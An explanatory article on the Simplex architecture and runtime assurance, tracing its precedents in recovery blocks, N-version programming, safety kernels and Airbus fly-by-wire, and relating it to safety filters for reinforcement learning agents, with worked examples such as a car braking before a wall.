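# The Simplex Architecture and Runtime Assurance as Precedents for Safety Filters on Learning Agents

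## What is the Simplex pattern?

The Simplex architecture lets a program that nobody has been able to verify control a machine that can do harm. The unverified program stays in control while the machine is in conditions from which a second, much simpler program could still keep it safe. When the machine reaches the limit of those conditions, the simpler program takes over. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the design as a way to upgrade a running system despite errors in the new software. The design was then under development at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Aerospace engineers have since broadened the idea under the name *runtime assurance*, and researchers who train learning programs now use related devices called shields and safety filters.

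### Good controllers without proofs

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the *plant*. It could be an aircraft, a pendulum or a car. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed. A *controller* reads the state and issues a *command*, such as a throttle setting, usually many times a second. To *verify* a controller means to establish that it meets its requirements, by proof, exhaustive analysis or testing. Commercial aviation, for example, requires evidence of safety for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022).

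Simple controllers can often meet such a standard, but they perform less well. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026), classical control methods come with stability proofs but are conservative, while controllers based on optimisation or learning perform well but lack formal verification. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for not trusting neural networks to control a machine. A network can fail when the world differs from its training data, a tiny malicious change to its input can produce a confident wrong answer, and the software that runs it has unpredictable delays. Despite recent progress in AI, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues,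 2026) still reports severe problems with scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large models.

The unverifiable component does not have to be software. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, who may press the button too often, but the pump as a whole must be certifiably safe. The paper's other example is an airliner whose flight guidance system is too complex for the highest level of software certification but steers an autopilot that has reached that level.

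### Three parts and one control step

Simplex has three parts besides the plant. The *advanced controller* is high-performance but unverified. The *fallback controller* is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the plant safe. The *decision module*, which also needs verification, determines at each control step which controller's command reaches the plant.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast, complicated one. They can let the fast program rearrange the list, while preventing it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, they run the slow program instead. The output is then always correct, however bad the fast program is. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

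A command to a physical machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the *right* command. But the decision module only has to check whether the command would leave the plant in a state the fallback controller can handle. Sha writes that "if a command might lead to instability, we always reject it"; otherwise the command goes through.

In a basic version, one control step runs as follows.

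1. Sensors report the current state. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which both controllers receive the sensor data and both compute a command.
2. The decision module takes the advanced controller's command and uses a model of the plant to predict the state it would produce by the next step.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the plant safe from that predicted state, the decision module passes the advanced command.
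4. If not, the decision module discards it and sends the fallback command instead.

The advanced controller is in charge by default and normally regains control once the danger has passed, which is called *reverse switching*. Some switching rules use only the current state, while others simulate a whole recovery in advance. All of them require a definition of which states the fallback controller can handle.

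### Why obeying the rules now is not enough

Checking only whether the plant is currently breaking a safety rule is too weak a test, because the plant may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is certain to crash.

A small model makes the point exact. A car at distance *d* from a wall drives straight towards it at speed *v*. In suitable units, the controller can command any acceleration between −1 (full braking) and +1 (full acceleration towards the wall). The only rule is that the car must not hit the wall.

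The *constraint set* is the set of states that break no safety rule at this moment. For the car, it contains every state in which *d* is at least zero, at any speed.

To find the states that are really safe, work out the stopping distance. At full braking the car loses one unit of speed per unit of time, so from speed *v* it needs a time *v* to stop. Its average speed while stopping is *v*/2, so it covers a distance of *v*²/2. It can stop before the wall only if that is no more than *d*, in other words if

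*v*² ≤ 2*d*.

At distance 2 the highest safe speed is therefore 2. At distance 0.5 it is 1. A car at distance 0.5 with speed 1.5 is inside the constraint set and past saving. (If the car is standing still or moving away from the wall, the condition on speed drops out.)

The states that pass this test form the *safe set*. In Simplex, these are the states from which the safety rules can hold for all future time with the fallback controller in charge. The safe set is useful because it is *forward invariant*. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if the plant, once inside the set, never leaves it while that controller is running. The car's safe set is forward invariant under full braking. As the car brakes, 2*d* and *v*² both fall at the rate 2*v*, so the safety margin 2*d* − *v*² stays constant. A car that starts braking with a margin of zero or more therefore still has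 that margin when it comes to rest.

As an example of how the decision module works, suppose the control step lasts 0.1 time units and the car is at distance 2 with speed 1.9, which leaves a margin of 0.39.

- Full acceleration would bring the car to distance 1.805 at speed 2.0. The margin would be 3.61 − 4.00, which is negative, so the decision module rejects the command.
- Coasting would bring it to distance 1.81 at speed 1.9, with a margin of 0.01. The decision module passes this command, just barely. It would reject the same command one step later.
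- Full braking brings the car to distance 1.815 at speed 1.8, and the margin is still 0.39.

The safe set depends on the fallback controller as well as on the plant. If the fallback braked at only half strength, the stopping distance would double, the condition would become *v*² ≤ *d*, and the highest safe speed at distance 2 would drop from 2 to about 1.4. The advanced controller would have fewer states in which it can safely operate, even though the car and the wall are the same. This is the main drawback of a gentle fallback, and Jäger and colleagues set out to reduce it by letting the system choose among several fallback controllers according to the situation.

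Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real example of the same relationship. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older control laws can stabilise.

### The central claim

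The central claim for Simplex is that safety does not depend on the advanced controller as long as the fallback controller and the decision module are correct and the plant behaves as modeled.

If the plant starts in the safe set, it stays there. At each step, the decision module either passes the advanced command, having checked that the next state lies in the safe set, or sends the fallback command, which keeps the plant in the safe set because that set is forward invariant under the fallback controller. The same reasoning then applies to the next step. This holds however the advanced controller chooses its commands, whether it is a neural network, a tired human or a buggy program.

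*S3A* (2012) describes the advantage of Simplex as the freedom to use high-performance components without fully verifying them. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety proof gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This appealed to people who wanted to upgrade software in running systems.

The claim depends heavily on its conditions. The fallback controller and the decision module must be correct, and they must also run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that in the original design, an operating system fault could crash either of them and leave the plant unprotected. An accurate model matters just as much. If a wet road cut the car's maximum braking from 1 to 0.8, a car at distance 2 and speed 2 would need 2.5 units to stop, but the decision module would have approved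 that state as safe. *Physical AI* (2026) lists other practical requirements, including fresh state estimates with justified error bounds and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching.

The claim also covers only safety. Hobbs and colleagues test the car model with an advanced controller that demands full acceleration towards the wall at every step. A correct decision module will keep that car from crashing, but it won't make the car do anything useful. They present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, and warn against using it in place of some confidence in the advanced controller. They also advise against it where a simple controller would do the whole job or where the advanced controller can be exhaustively verified, since runtime assurance costs money, adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to target.

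### Programs that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer defines the reward, a number that scores what happens. As the agent learns, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions. In control terms, the policy is a controller and an action is a command.

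A reinforcement learning agent is a clear example of an unverified controller. Early in training its actions may be close to random, and in the plain form of the method it learns to avoid walls by hitting them. This is harmless in a simulator but can wreck a real car. Because training keeps changing the policy, verifying one version may not cover the next.

One response is to penalise dangerous behaviour in the reward. Hobbs and colleagues object that the right penalty is hard to set and doesn't guarantee safety once the agent is operating. The alternative is a *safety filter*, a runtime assurance mechanism between the agent and the plant that passes safe commands and changes unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the filter's purpose as enforcing hard safety constraints during interaction while leaving the policy free to pursue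 its task whenever possible. A *shield* is a safety filter that engineers compute from a formal specification and a discrete model of the plant.

Safety filters closely resemble Simplex. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a safety filter as a fallback policy, a monitor that judges proposed actions and an intervention scheme that overrides the bad ones. Its condition for lasting safety likewise starts from a set that the fallback policy can keep invariant. The resemblance doesn't by itself show that one came from the other. Hobbs and colleagues remark that people in many fields have independently reinvented runtime assurance.

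### One pattern, many names

That history has left the literature with several names for nearly everything.

| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | The high-performance controller that nobody has verified | Complex, primary, high-performance, nominal or unverified controller; task controller |
| Fallback controller | The simple controller that takes over to keep the plant safe | Baseline, backup, safety, safe, recovery, reversionary or high-assurance controller; fallback policy |
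| Decision module | The component that decides which command reaches the plant | Safety monitor; boundary monitor and decision logic; monitor and intervention scheme |
| Constraint set | The states that break no safety rule at this moment | Allowable set |
| Safe set | The states from which the safety rules can hold for all future time | Recovery region, safety envelope, safe operational region |
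| Runtime assurance | Any mechanism that checks an unverified controller's commands during operation and replaces or alters unsafe ones | RTA, safety filtering, active safety, sandboxing |

"Baseline controller" usually means the fallback, as in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), but Hobbs and colleagues found it also used for the advanced controller. They also distinguish a recovery controller, which handles the emergency and returns control as soon as possible, from a reversionary controller, which keeps control and completes the task with lower performance.

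## How was complex software guarded before Simplex?

By the time the Simplex papers appeared in the 1990s, engineers had spent about twenty years guarding software they did not fully trust. They used four main methods: testing a program's output and trying another program if the test failed, letting several programs vote, placing a small trusted program in front of dangerous equipment, and pairing computers that check each other. Simplex shares something with all four, and a 1983 proposal is nearly the same design.

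### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's group at Newcastle introduced the *recovery block* in 1975, as Randell and Xu (2025) recall in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, Randell (1978) wanted to cope with leftover mistakes in a program's design as well as occasional hardware failures. A copy of a badly designed program contains the same mistake, so the spare has to be a different program.

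A recovery block has a primary program, one or more alternates, and an *acceptance test*. It works as follows.

1. The primary program runs. Just before it first changes any variable that the rest of the system uses, the computer saves the old value.
2. The acceptance test checks the result.
3. If the result passes, the system carries on and ignores the alternates.
4. If the result fails, or the program crashes or runs out of time, the computer restores the saved values and runs the next alternate.
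5. If no alternate passes, the whole block has failed, and any larger recovery block around it tries its own alternate.

Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, gives a sorting example much like the one Sha later used to explain Simplex. Three sorting programs are arranged in sequence, with the fastest first. The acceptance test checks that the output is in order and that its items add up to the same total as the input. Comparing totals takes less computation than checking that the items are the same, but it can miss errors. For example, a program that received 4 and 1 and returned 2 and 3 would pass.

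The quality of the acceptance test matters more than the number of alternates. Let *f* be the chance that the primary program makes a random coding error, and *g* the chance that the test misses it. For a single block, the chance of an undetected error falls from *f* to about *gf*. Melliar-Smith found that having more than two programs in the block makes almost no difference to this figure, because an error the test misses never triggers an alternate.

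Some mistakes, such as an error in the specification, can make the primary program, the alternates and the acceptance test all wrong in the same way. Melliar-Smith calls the rate of such errors *F* and assumes that recovery blocks do not catch them, so the total rate of undetected errors falls from *f* + *F* to about *gf* + *F*. Suppose random errors occur ten times in a million runs (*f*), shared errors occur once in a million (*F*), and the test misses a tenth of the random ones (*g*). The recovery block then cuts undetected errors from eleven per million runs to two, and even a perfect test would leave one.

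Restoring the old state is also difficult. When several programs exchange messages, returning one to an earlier state can force the others to go back as well, until none of them has a usable saved state. Randell's group called this the domino effect. A computer can also restore only its own memory, so if a faulty controller has spent ten seconds pitching an aircraft upwards, resetting the variables does not bring the nose down.

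The 1983 proposal that resembles Simplex appears in the same NASA report, and Melliar-Smith credits the suggestion to NASA staff. Suppose a manufacturer develops its first flight-control program using very expensive methods such as formal proof. These methods only work on fairly simple programs, so the result will be safe but may give a poor ride and waste fuel. The manufacturer will want to improve it, but the improved versions may be less reliable. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would install each improved version as the primary program and keep the original as an alternate, with an acceptance test validated to the same standard as the original. The system would then have an unverified program, a verified fallback and a verified check. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi had the same purpose twelve years later.

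The difficulty is the acceptance test. Melliar-Smith would derive it from the program's specification, which suits sorting, where a correct output is easy to describe. It is much less clear what to check about a single command to move an aircraft's elevator by two degrees.

### Letting programs vote

In *N-version programming*, a vote replaces the acceptance test. Several teams each write the program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, points out that one general voting rule can work for any program, while an acceptance test has to be specific to each service.

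The method looks attractive if the versions fail independently. If each fails on one input in a thousand, two given versions would fail together on one in a million, and a vote among three would go wrong about three times in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

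Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

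Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

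The students had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, handled the case where the angle is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. All the faults that Knight and Leveson analysed as common involved programs from both universities. One likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

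Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three, an improvement by a factor of about 17. If the same programs had failed independently, the factor would have been several hundred.

Avizienis and his former students objected that the result came from a casual process, with classroom programmers, too little testing and a small problem. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had been more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the one their critics recommended and also rejected independence. The UCLA study that the critics cited against them had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures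 coincided. Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument, although they agreed from the start that their result might not extend to other kinds of program.

For the most dangerous systems, it may not matter much who is right. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliabilities these systems need. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same one.

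Voting has another problem when the program is a controller, because two good controllers can respond to the same situation with different commands, and a voter would register a disagreement where nothing is wrong. Designers can avoid this by requiring every version to use the same algorithm, but then any mistake in the algorithm will be in every version. A UCLA team that wrote six versions of a flight-control program used a single algorithm, partly because it would have been difficult to prove that different algorithms would always produce matching outputs.

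### Safety kernels

A *security kernel* is a small program that controls all access to protected information. Its designers assume that an attacker may have written the rest of the software to bypass it, so the protection must not depend on how that software behaves. In the 1980s, several researchers asked whether a similar kernel could stop software from causing physical harm.

Nancy Leveson's *Building Safe Software* (1986) divides the states a program can produce into correct and incorrect ones, and the incorrect ones into safe and unsafe. Showing that a program never reaches an unsafe state is usually much less work than showing that it is always correct. Such safety requirements include what a system must *not* do, and a kernel might be able to enforce them.

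Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, worked out what such a kernel can promise. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain *faults of commission*, in other words that the system will not do certain forbidden things. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's formal version. Let *P* be the safety property, let *op* stand for any operation inside or outside the kernel, and let *op*\* be the set of all sequences of such operations. The designer has to show that

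for every α in *op*\*, *P*(α) holds.

In words, the property survives whatever the rest of the software does, in any order.

Ammann lists two conditions. The kernel must control everything that the safety property mentions, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the property false. He illustrates both with a traffic light controller, whose software can run to more than ten megabytes of source code, more than anyone wants to verify. The kernel is a small part that handles every change of signal. If the software requests a green light while a conflicting direction is not yet red, or has not been red for long enough, the kernel rejects the request. But a short circuit can still light two conflicting green lamps at once, because the kernel controls the commands and not the wiring. Existing installations have a separate hardware unit that monitors the lamps, and Ammann keeps it for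 this reason.

The hardware unit alone would not be enough either, since it enforces only a general minimum of 2.6 seconds between conflicting greens. If an engineer sets a six-second minimum for a particular junction, the unit will still allow a five-second gap. A kernel configured with the local setting would reject it.

Rushby's formula also shows why a kernel that only accepts or refuses requests cannot ensure that a required action happens. The sequences in *op*\* include the one in which the untrusted software makes no requests. That sequence satisfies the property "no two conflicting lights are green" but not "the side street eventually gets a green light".

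This limit matters in practice because many safety rules require an action. Knight and Wika's *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* lists 42 rules for an experimental device that steers a small magnet through a patient's brain and 43 for a research reactor at the University of Virginia. Some are plain prohibitions, which a kernel handles well, such as the rule that the X-ray source must have been off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again. Others require a single drastic response, such as cutting the coil currents to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second. A kernel can enforce that rule if it has its own access to the speed measurement and the authority to cut the currents. But another rule requires the reactor's regulating rod to be adjusted at least once a second, according to the power output. To guarantee that, the kernel would need its own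 controller.

Knight and Wika sorted the rules into twelve categories and planned to have their kernel enforce the six that relate most directly to the devices. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) explains that the kernel also had to work on top of software that might be faulty. In his dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, Wika concluded that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of rules despite some component failures, and showed that a tool could generate the kernel's code from a written list of the rules. Shields for reinforcement learning agents also start from a written specification.

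### Computers in pairs

Some simpler systems can respond to every problem by switching something off, but airliners can't. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area that ran on two different programs and turned red if the two disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the computer controlling the slats and flaps, and the crew could land without it. On the A320, Airbus put all the control surfaces under electrical control, so the system as a whole had to keep working.

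Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, of Airbus, describe the solution in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. Each flight-control computer consists of two computers with different software. The *command channel* moves the control surface, and the *monitoring channel* checks that the command channel is working. When their results differ significantly, a channel that detects the difference disconnects the computer from the outside, and a standby computer takes over almost at once. On the A340-600, for example, pitch control passes from the first primary computer to the second and then to the secondary computers, and one computer is enough to fly the aircraft.

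This arrangement catches a broken processor or a programming error in one channel, but not an error that both channels share, because then they agree. Airbus therefore uses two different types of computer. The secondary computers have different processors and a different functional specification from the primary ones. They are also simpler, with fewer functions like protection against leaving the safe range of flight. Traverse and colleagues count four different software packages, one for each channel of each type. On one A320 flight, an air-conditioning failure let the computers overheat, and both of the more elaborate ones stopped working. The Airbus engineers cite this as a case where having a second type was useful.

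An elaborate computer backed by a simpler one closely resembles Simplex, but there are two large differences. First, Airbus develops both types to the highest level of software assurance and treats the simpler one as extra protection against any remaining mistakes, rather than as a reason to accept an unverified computer. Second, control usually passes to the next computer because the current one has failed or disconnected itself, regardless of how the aircraft is flying.

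Airbus does have one rule that depends on the aircraft's condition. If the inputs to the system are far outside the certified range, the computer replaces its normal control law with a very simple one based only on the positions of the sticks and control surfaces. A Simplex decision module would switch earlier, while the aircraft was still in a state from which the simple controller was known to be able to recover.

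Timing also matters for the Boeing 777, which Sha treats as an example of his principle. Its secondary control laws, taken from the 747, suit the role of fallback controller. But a Simplex system needs a switch to those laws that is triggered when the aircraft is about to leave the conditions they can stabilise. A switch that waits for a failed sensor or computer would protect passengers from broken equipment, but not from a normal control law that ran as written and flew the aircraft into conditions the older laws could not handle. The 777 therefore supports Sha's point about pairing a complex controller with a proven one more clearly than it supports switching based on the aircraft's state.

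### Judging a command

None of these designs included a general way to tell whether a command is safe for a moving machine when the correct command is unknown. Comparing the outputs of two computers cannot expose a bad command that both produce. An acceptance test can catch such a command, but only if someone can specify what to test for.

The car from the previous section shows why fixed limits are not enough. Suppose a safety kernel sits between the advanced controller and the car and enforces a maximum acceleration. At speed 1.9, a moment of full acceleration is harmless if the wall is 100 units away, but if the wall is 2 units away, the car will be going too fast to stop. No fixed limit on acceleration separates these cases. A fixed speed limit also fails, because a car at speed 1 can stop if the wall is 0.5 units away but not if it is 0.4 units away.

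Refusing a command is also not always safe. When the traffic light kernel refuses a request, the lights stay as they are and nobody gets hurt. If a kernel in the car refuses a command to accelerate and does nothing else, the car coasts into the wall. The kernel needs a safe command to send instead, and it has to step in while that command can still work. For the car, that takes the stopping-distance test from the previous section. An engineer can write that test only if they know how the car moves and how hard it can brake.

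The Simplex designers got this kind of condition from control theory. It let them pair two controllers that met the same safety requirement but could produce different outputs, an idea they called *analytic redundancy*.

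## What did the original Simplex design do?

The Simplex designers wanted to let engineers change the software in factories and weapons without shutting them down. They did not design Simplex for programs that learn.

The 1995 report by Sha and colleagues opens with two anecdotes. In the first, a research department found a way to improve a manufacturing process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The software change was minor, but the technician who wrote the existing programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to make the change. In the second, a factory replaced a broken machine with a better one from a new vendor, and connecting it to everything else cost several times as much as the machine.

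Military systems had the same problem over longer periods. In *Designing for evolvability*, Gagliardi, Rajkumar and Sha (1996) point out that defence systems, factories and airliner electronics stay in service for a few years to a few decades, while technology and customers' goals change. Commercial off-the-shelf parts made such systems more affordable, but vendors then decided when upgrades arrived. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wrote in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (1996) that some of the new parts would inevitably contain bugs.

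### The upgrade paradox

The standard protection for a critical system was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority's output. This makes the program awkward to upgrade. If engineers install a better program on one of three computers, the other two outvote it whenever its output differs from theirs, so the upgrade has no effect. If they install it on two, its output is always used, even when it is wrong. Sha and colleagues call this the *upgrade paradox*.

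N-version programming doesn't solve this, because the versions must still give the same output for the same input, even if they work differently inside. Sha and colleagues call this *functional redundancy*. Under *analytic redundancy*, the outputs may differ as long as both programs satisfy a shared set of requirements. One of their examples is an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks. The masks work much less well, but both supply enough oxygen to keep the passengers alive.

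For a controller, the shared requirements form a *consistency model*, which covers the inputs (such as how often a controller must read the sensors), the outputs and the state of the plant. The model places no conditions on the controller's internals, so an old program and a new one with quite different specifications can both satisfy it. Engineers can also add a rough comparison of outputs. When the plant is far from its target, any reasonable controller will push the plant hard towards it, so a new controller that does something else is probably faulty.

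The conditions on the plant are based on three kinds of state. *Mishap states* involve damage or injury. *Operational states* are the ones the application needs to do its job. All other states are *hazardous states*. For example, a child-proof medicine bottle is in a hazardous state when someone has pushed down the cap but not yet turned it. The *safety margin* is the shortest distance between the operational states and the mishap states. If the states are discrete, it is the smallest number of hazardous states between them.

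Much then depends on how the engineer draws the boundary of the operational states. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, a boundary that ignored the car's speed would be useless. Sha dealt with this problem more directly in 2001.

### Replacing a controller while it runs

The basic building block in the 1995 design is the *replacement unit*, which consists of one or more running programs. Replacement units communicate in a standard way, so engineers can swap one for another. Each subsystem contains *application units*, which do the subsystem's work, and a management unit, which carries out upgrades and handles faults. If the plant would be unsafe when its controller stops, the subsystem also needs a *safety unit*, which contains the fallback controller.

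Application units can communicate only with each other and with the safety unit, which handles all messages to other parts of the system and may also handle commands to physical devices. This lets the safety unit confine a faulty application unit to safe operational states.

An upgrade has four stages.

1. The system creates the new unit alongside the old one.
2. The new unit receives live inputs, along with any stored information it needs, and starts computing. The system monitors its output but does not use it.
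3. The upgrade manager waits until that output has settled.
4. The system turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new unit's. It can then delete the old unit.

Without the middle two stages, the new controller would take over with no information about what the plant had been doing, and could jolt it. When several units have to change together, the system waits for all of them to settle, then switches them as close to simultaneously as the computers' clocks allow. If any switch fails, the system can go back to the old units. Units that each work can still be inconsistent with one another, for example if one sends distances in metres and another expects feet. In *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, Feiler and Li proposed analysing Simplex systems in advance to find inconsistent combinations and ways back to consistent ones.

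Sha and colleagues expected engineers to surround a new component with safety checks and detailed monitoring, then remove some of these as the risk decreased. Removing them makes sense for a program that stays the same after installation, but it is harder to justify for an agent that keeps learning, because each change to its policy is in effect another upgrade.

A faulty program can also do harm by using too much processor time. If an application unit gets stuck in a loop, the fallback controller may never run. The system can measure each application unit's processor time and compare it with the expected amount, but this needs operating system support and itself uses processor time. Alternatively, the system can give safety units higher priority than application units. A safety unit that needs 2 milliseconds out of every 10 will then get them, even if an application unit loops forever.

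The priority method also complicates scheduling. Simplex uses *rate monotonic scheduling*, which normally gives the highest priority to the tasks that run most often and guarantees that every task meets its deadline if the total load stays below a threshold. Giving a safety unit priority over an application unit that runs more often breaks this order, so engineers have to include the resulting delay when they calculate whether every task will meet its deadline.

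### Three computers and a leader

The design described so far can run on one computer, but that computer may fail. For systems with three computers, Sha and colleagues replaced the usual vote with a *leadership protocol*. One computer, the leader, controls the plant, while the other two check whether it is respecting the consistency model. If both conclude that it is not, they remove it and one of them takes over. Because both must agree, one faulty computer cannot remove a good leader by itself. The protocol also resolves the upgrade paradox, because an upgraded computer can become leader and improve the control of the plant while the other two still run the old software.

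The protocol comes with a time limit. If a violation becomes detectable at time *t*, the others will remove the leader no later than

*t* + 2*T*max,

where *T*max is the longest interval at which any of the three computers reads its sensors. The computers do not have to run in step or read their sensors equally often. The design can tolerate any number of application errors in the complex controller, and even sabotage, provided the sabotage affects only one computer. After a leader fails, the remaining two continue as a pair.

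The limit is useful only if the plant can stay safe during the delay. Suppose *T*max is 0.1 time units in the car example. A faulty leader can then keep accelerating towards the wall for another 0.2 units after the violation becomes detectable. At distance 2, the car can stop from a speed of 2 if it brakes immediately. To allow for the delay, the consistency model would have to treat any speed above about 1.6 as a violation.

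### The pendulum and other prototypes

Sha and colleagues built two demonstrations. In the simpler one, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing upright on a cart that moves back and forth along a track. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it was running and insert any bugs they liked at the application level. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains how the system switched between controllers. The model of the pendulum had two limits on the rod's angle and the cart's position. The outer limit marked where the rod would fall, and the inner one left a margin before that point. The uploaded controller ran as long as the pendulum stayed within the inner limit, and the simple controller took over when it did not.

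The other demonstration used three computers and the leadership protocol. Sha and colleagues report that no error on the upgraded computer, and no malicious change by someone with full administrator access to it, could make the control worse.

They say the pendulum shows that performance "can only be improved but not degraded". That claim is too strong for a demonstration that was not a measured trial. They did not report how many people tried to break the system, what bugs those people inserted, or how often the simple controller had to take over. The demonstration is good evidence that the mechanism worked on a small plant that engineers can model accurately. The claim that no bug could make the pendulum fall depends on the proof and its assumptions.

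Two more prototypes followed. The US Navy funded a diving controller. Crenshaw describes the setup as a capsule that imitates a submarine, sliding up and down a metal rod in a five-foot water tank as a pump moves air in and out of the capsule. Its purpose was robustness rather than upgrades. It had four redundant control systems, each with a simple and a complex controller, plus another safety controller in case the decision module lost contact with all four. The third prototype was a study of advanced manoeuvring control for the F-16 fighter. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *A Technical History of the SEI* (2016), the Air Force funded this study, which used Lockheed Martin's simulator.

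The Software Engineering Institute also lists the F-22 and F-35 fighters as notable applications of Simplex principles, citing Defense Department leaders' acknowledgment of its support during the development of those aircraft. It does not identify the functions involved, so it is hard to tell how closely they followed the design. In 2008, Crenshaw thought the architecture had been difficult to use because it was unclear what kinds of problem it solved. She also found its cost hard to predict without building prototypes.

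### Why rely on one simple program?

*Dependable system upgrade* (1998) still dealt with online upgrades and used analytically redundant controllers to make them dependable. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) asked the more general question of whether having several different programs makes a system more robust.

He started from three postulates, which Foo sets out in a slide presentation of the paper, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. More complex software has more bugs. Some bugs are harder to remove than others, so each extra unit of effort achieves less. And budgets are finite, so a team that writes three programs can spend only a third as much effort on each. A simple formula that fits these postulates is

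*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*).

Here *R* is the chance that a program runs for time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it. Complexity here means how much there is to check, so a component that engineers have already verified and can reuse unchanged adds none. An old, well-understood controller can therefore count as simple.

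The table applies the formula to five designs. It uses units in which *kCt* equals 1 for a complex program, and the simple program is a tenth as complex. Each design divides its budget equally among its programs. The calculation follows Sha in assuming that programs fail independently and that any test used to choose between them is perfect.

| Design | Chance of failure, budget 10 | Chance of failure, budget 100 |
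|---|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Three complex programs, majority vote | 16.7% | 0.26% |
| Two complex programs and a test | 3.3% | 0.039% |
| Three complex programs and a test | 1.7% | 0.0026% |
| One complex program, one simple program and a test | 0.36% | 0.0040% |

The best support for Sha's view comes from comparing the two designs that each have two programs and a test. Replacing the complex backup with a simple one cuts the chance of failure by a factor of nine or ten at either budget.

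The case against voting is weaker. Foo summarises Sha's result as one program beating three-version voting nearly all the time, which is true at the smaller budget. But under the same formula, voting is more reliable once a single program's reliability exceeds about 96%, and flight-control software has to be far more reliable than that. With the larger budget, three complex programs and a test are slightly more reliable than the design with a simple backup.

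These results for diverse programs assume that the programs fail independently. Sha made that assumption to be fair to the other side, but said independence would be hard to achieve in practice, and Knight and Leveson's experiment supports him. Even so, their groups of three programs failed about 17 times less often than single programs. If dividing the budget made each program fail three times as often, a voting group of three would still fail five or six times less often than one program built with the whole budget. This estimate is rough because the factor of 17 might not hold for programs written with less effort.

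The Software Engineering Institute is relying on a model, not an experiment, when it cites this paper as showing that Simplex "significantly outperforms" N-version programming under a wide range of conditions. Many other curves would satisfy the three postulates, and the choice of curve affects how much a team loses by dividing its effort. Popov and Strigini argue in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that people cannot rationally settle whether diverse programs are better than one well-engineered program until they agree how to estimate the benefit of diversity in a given situation.

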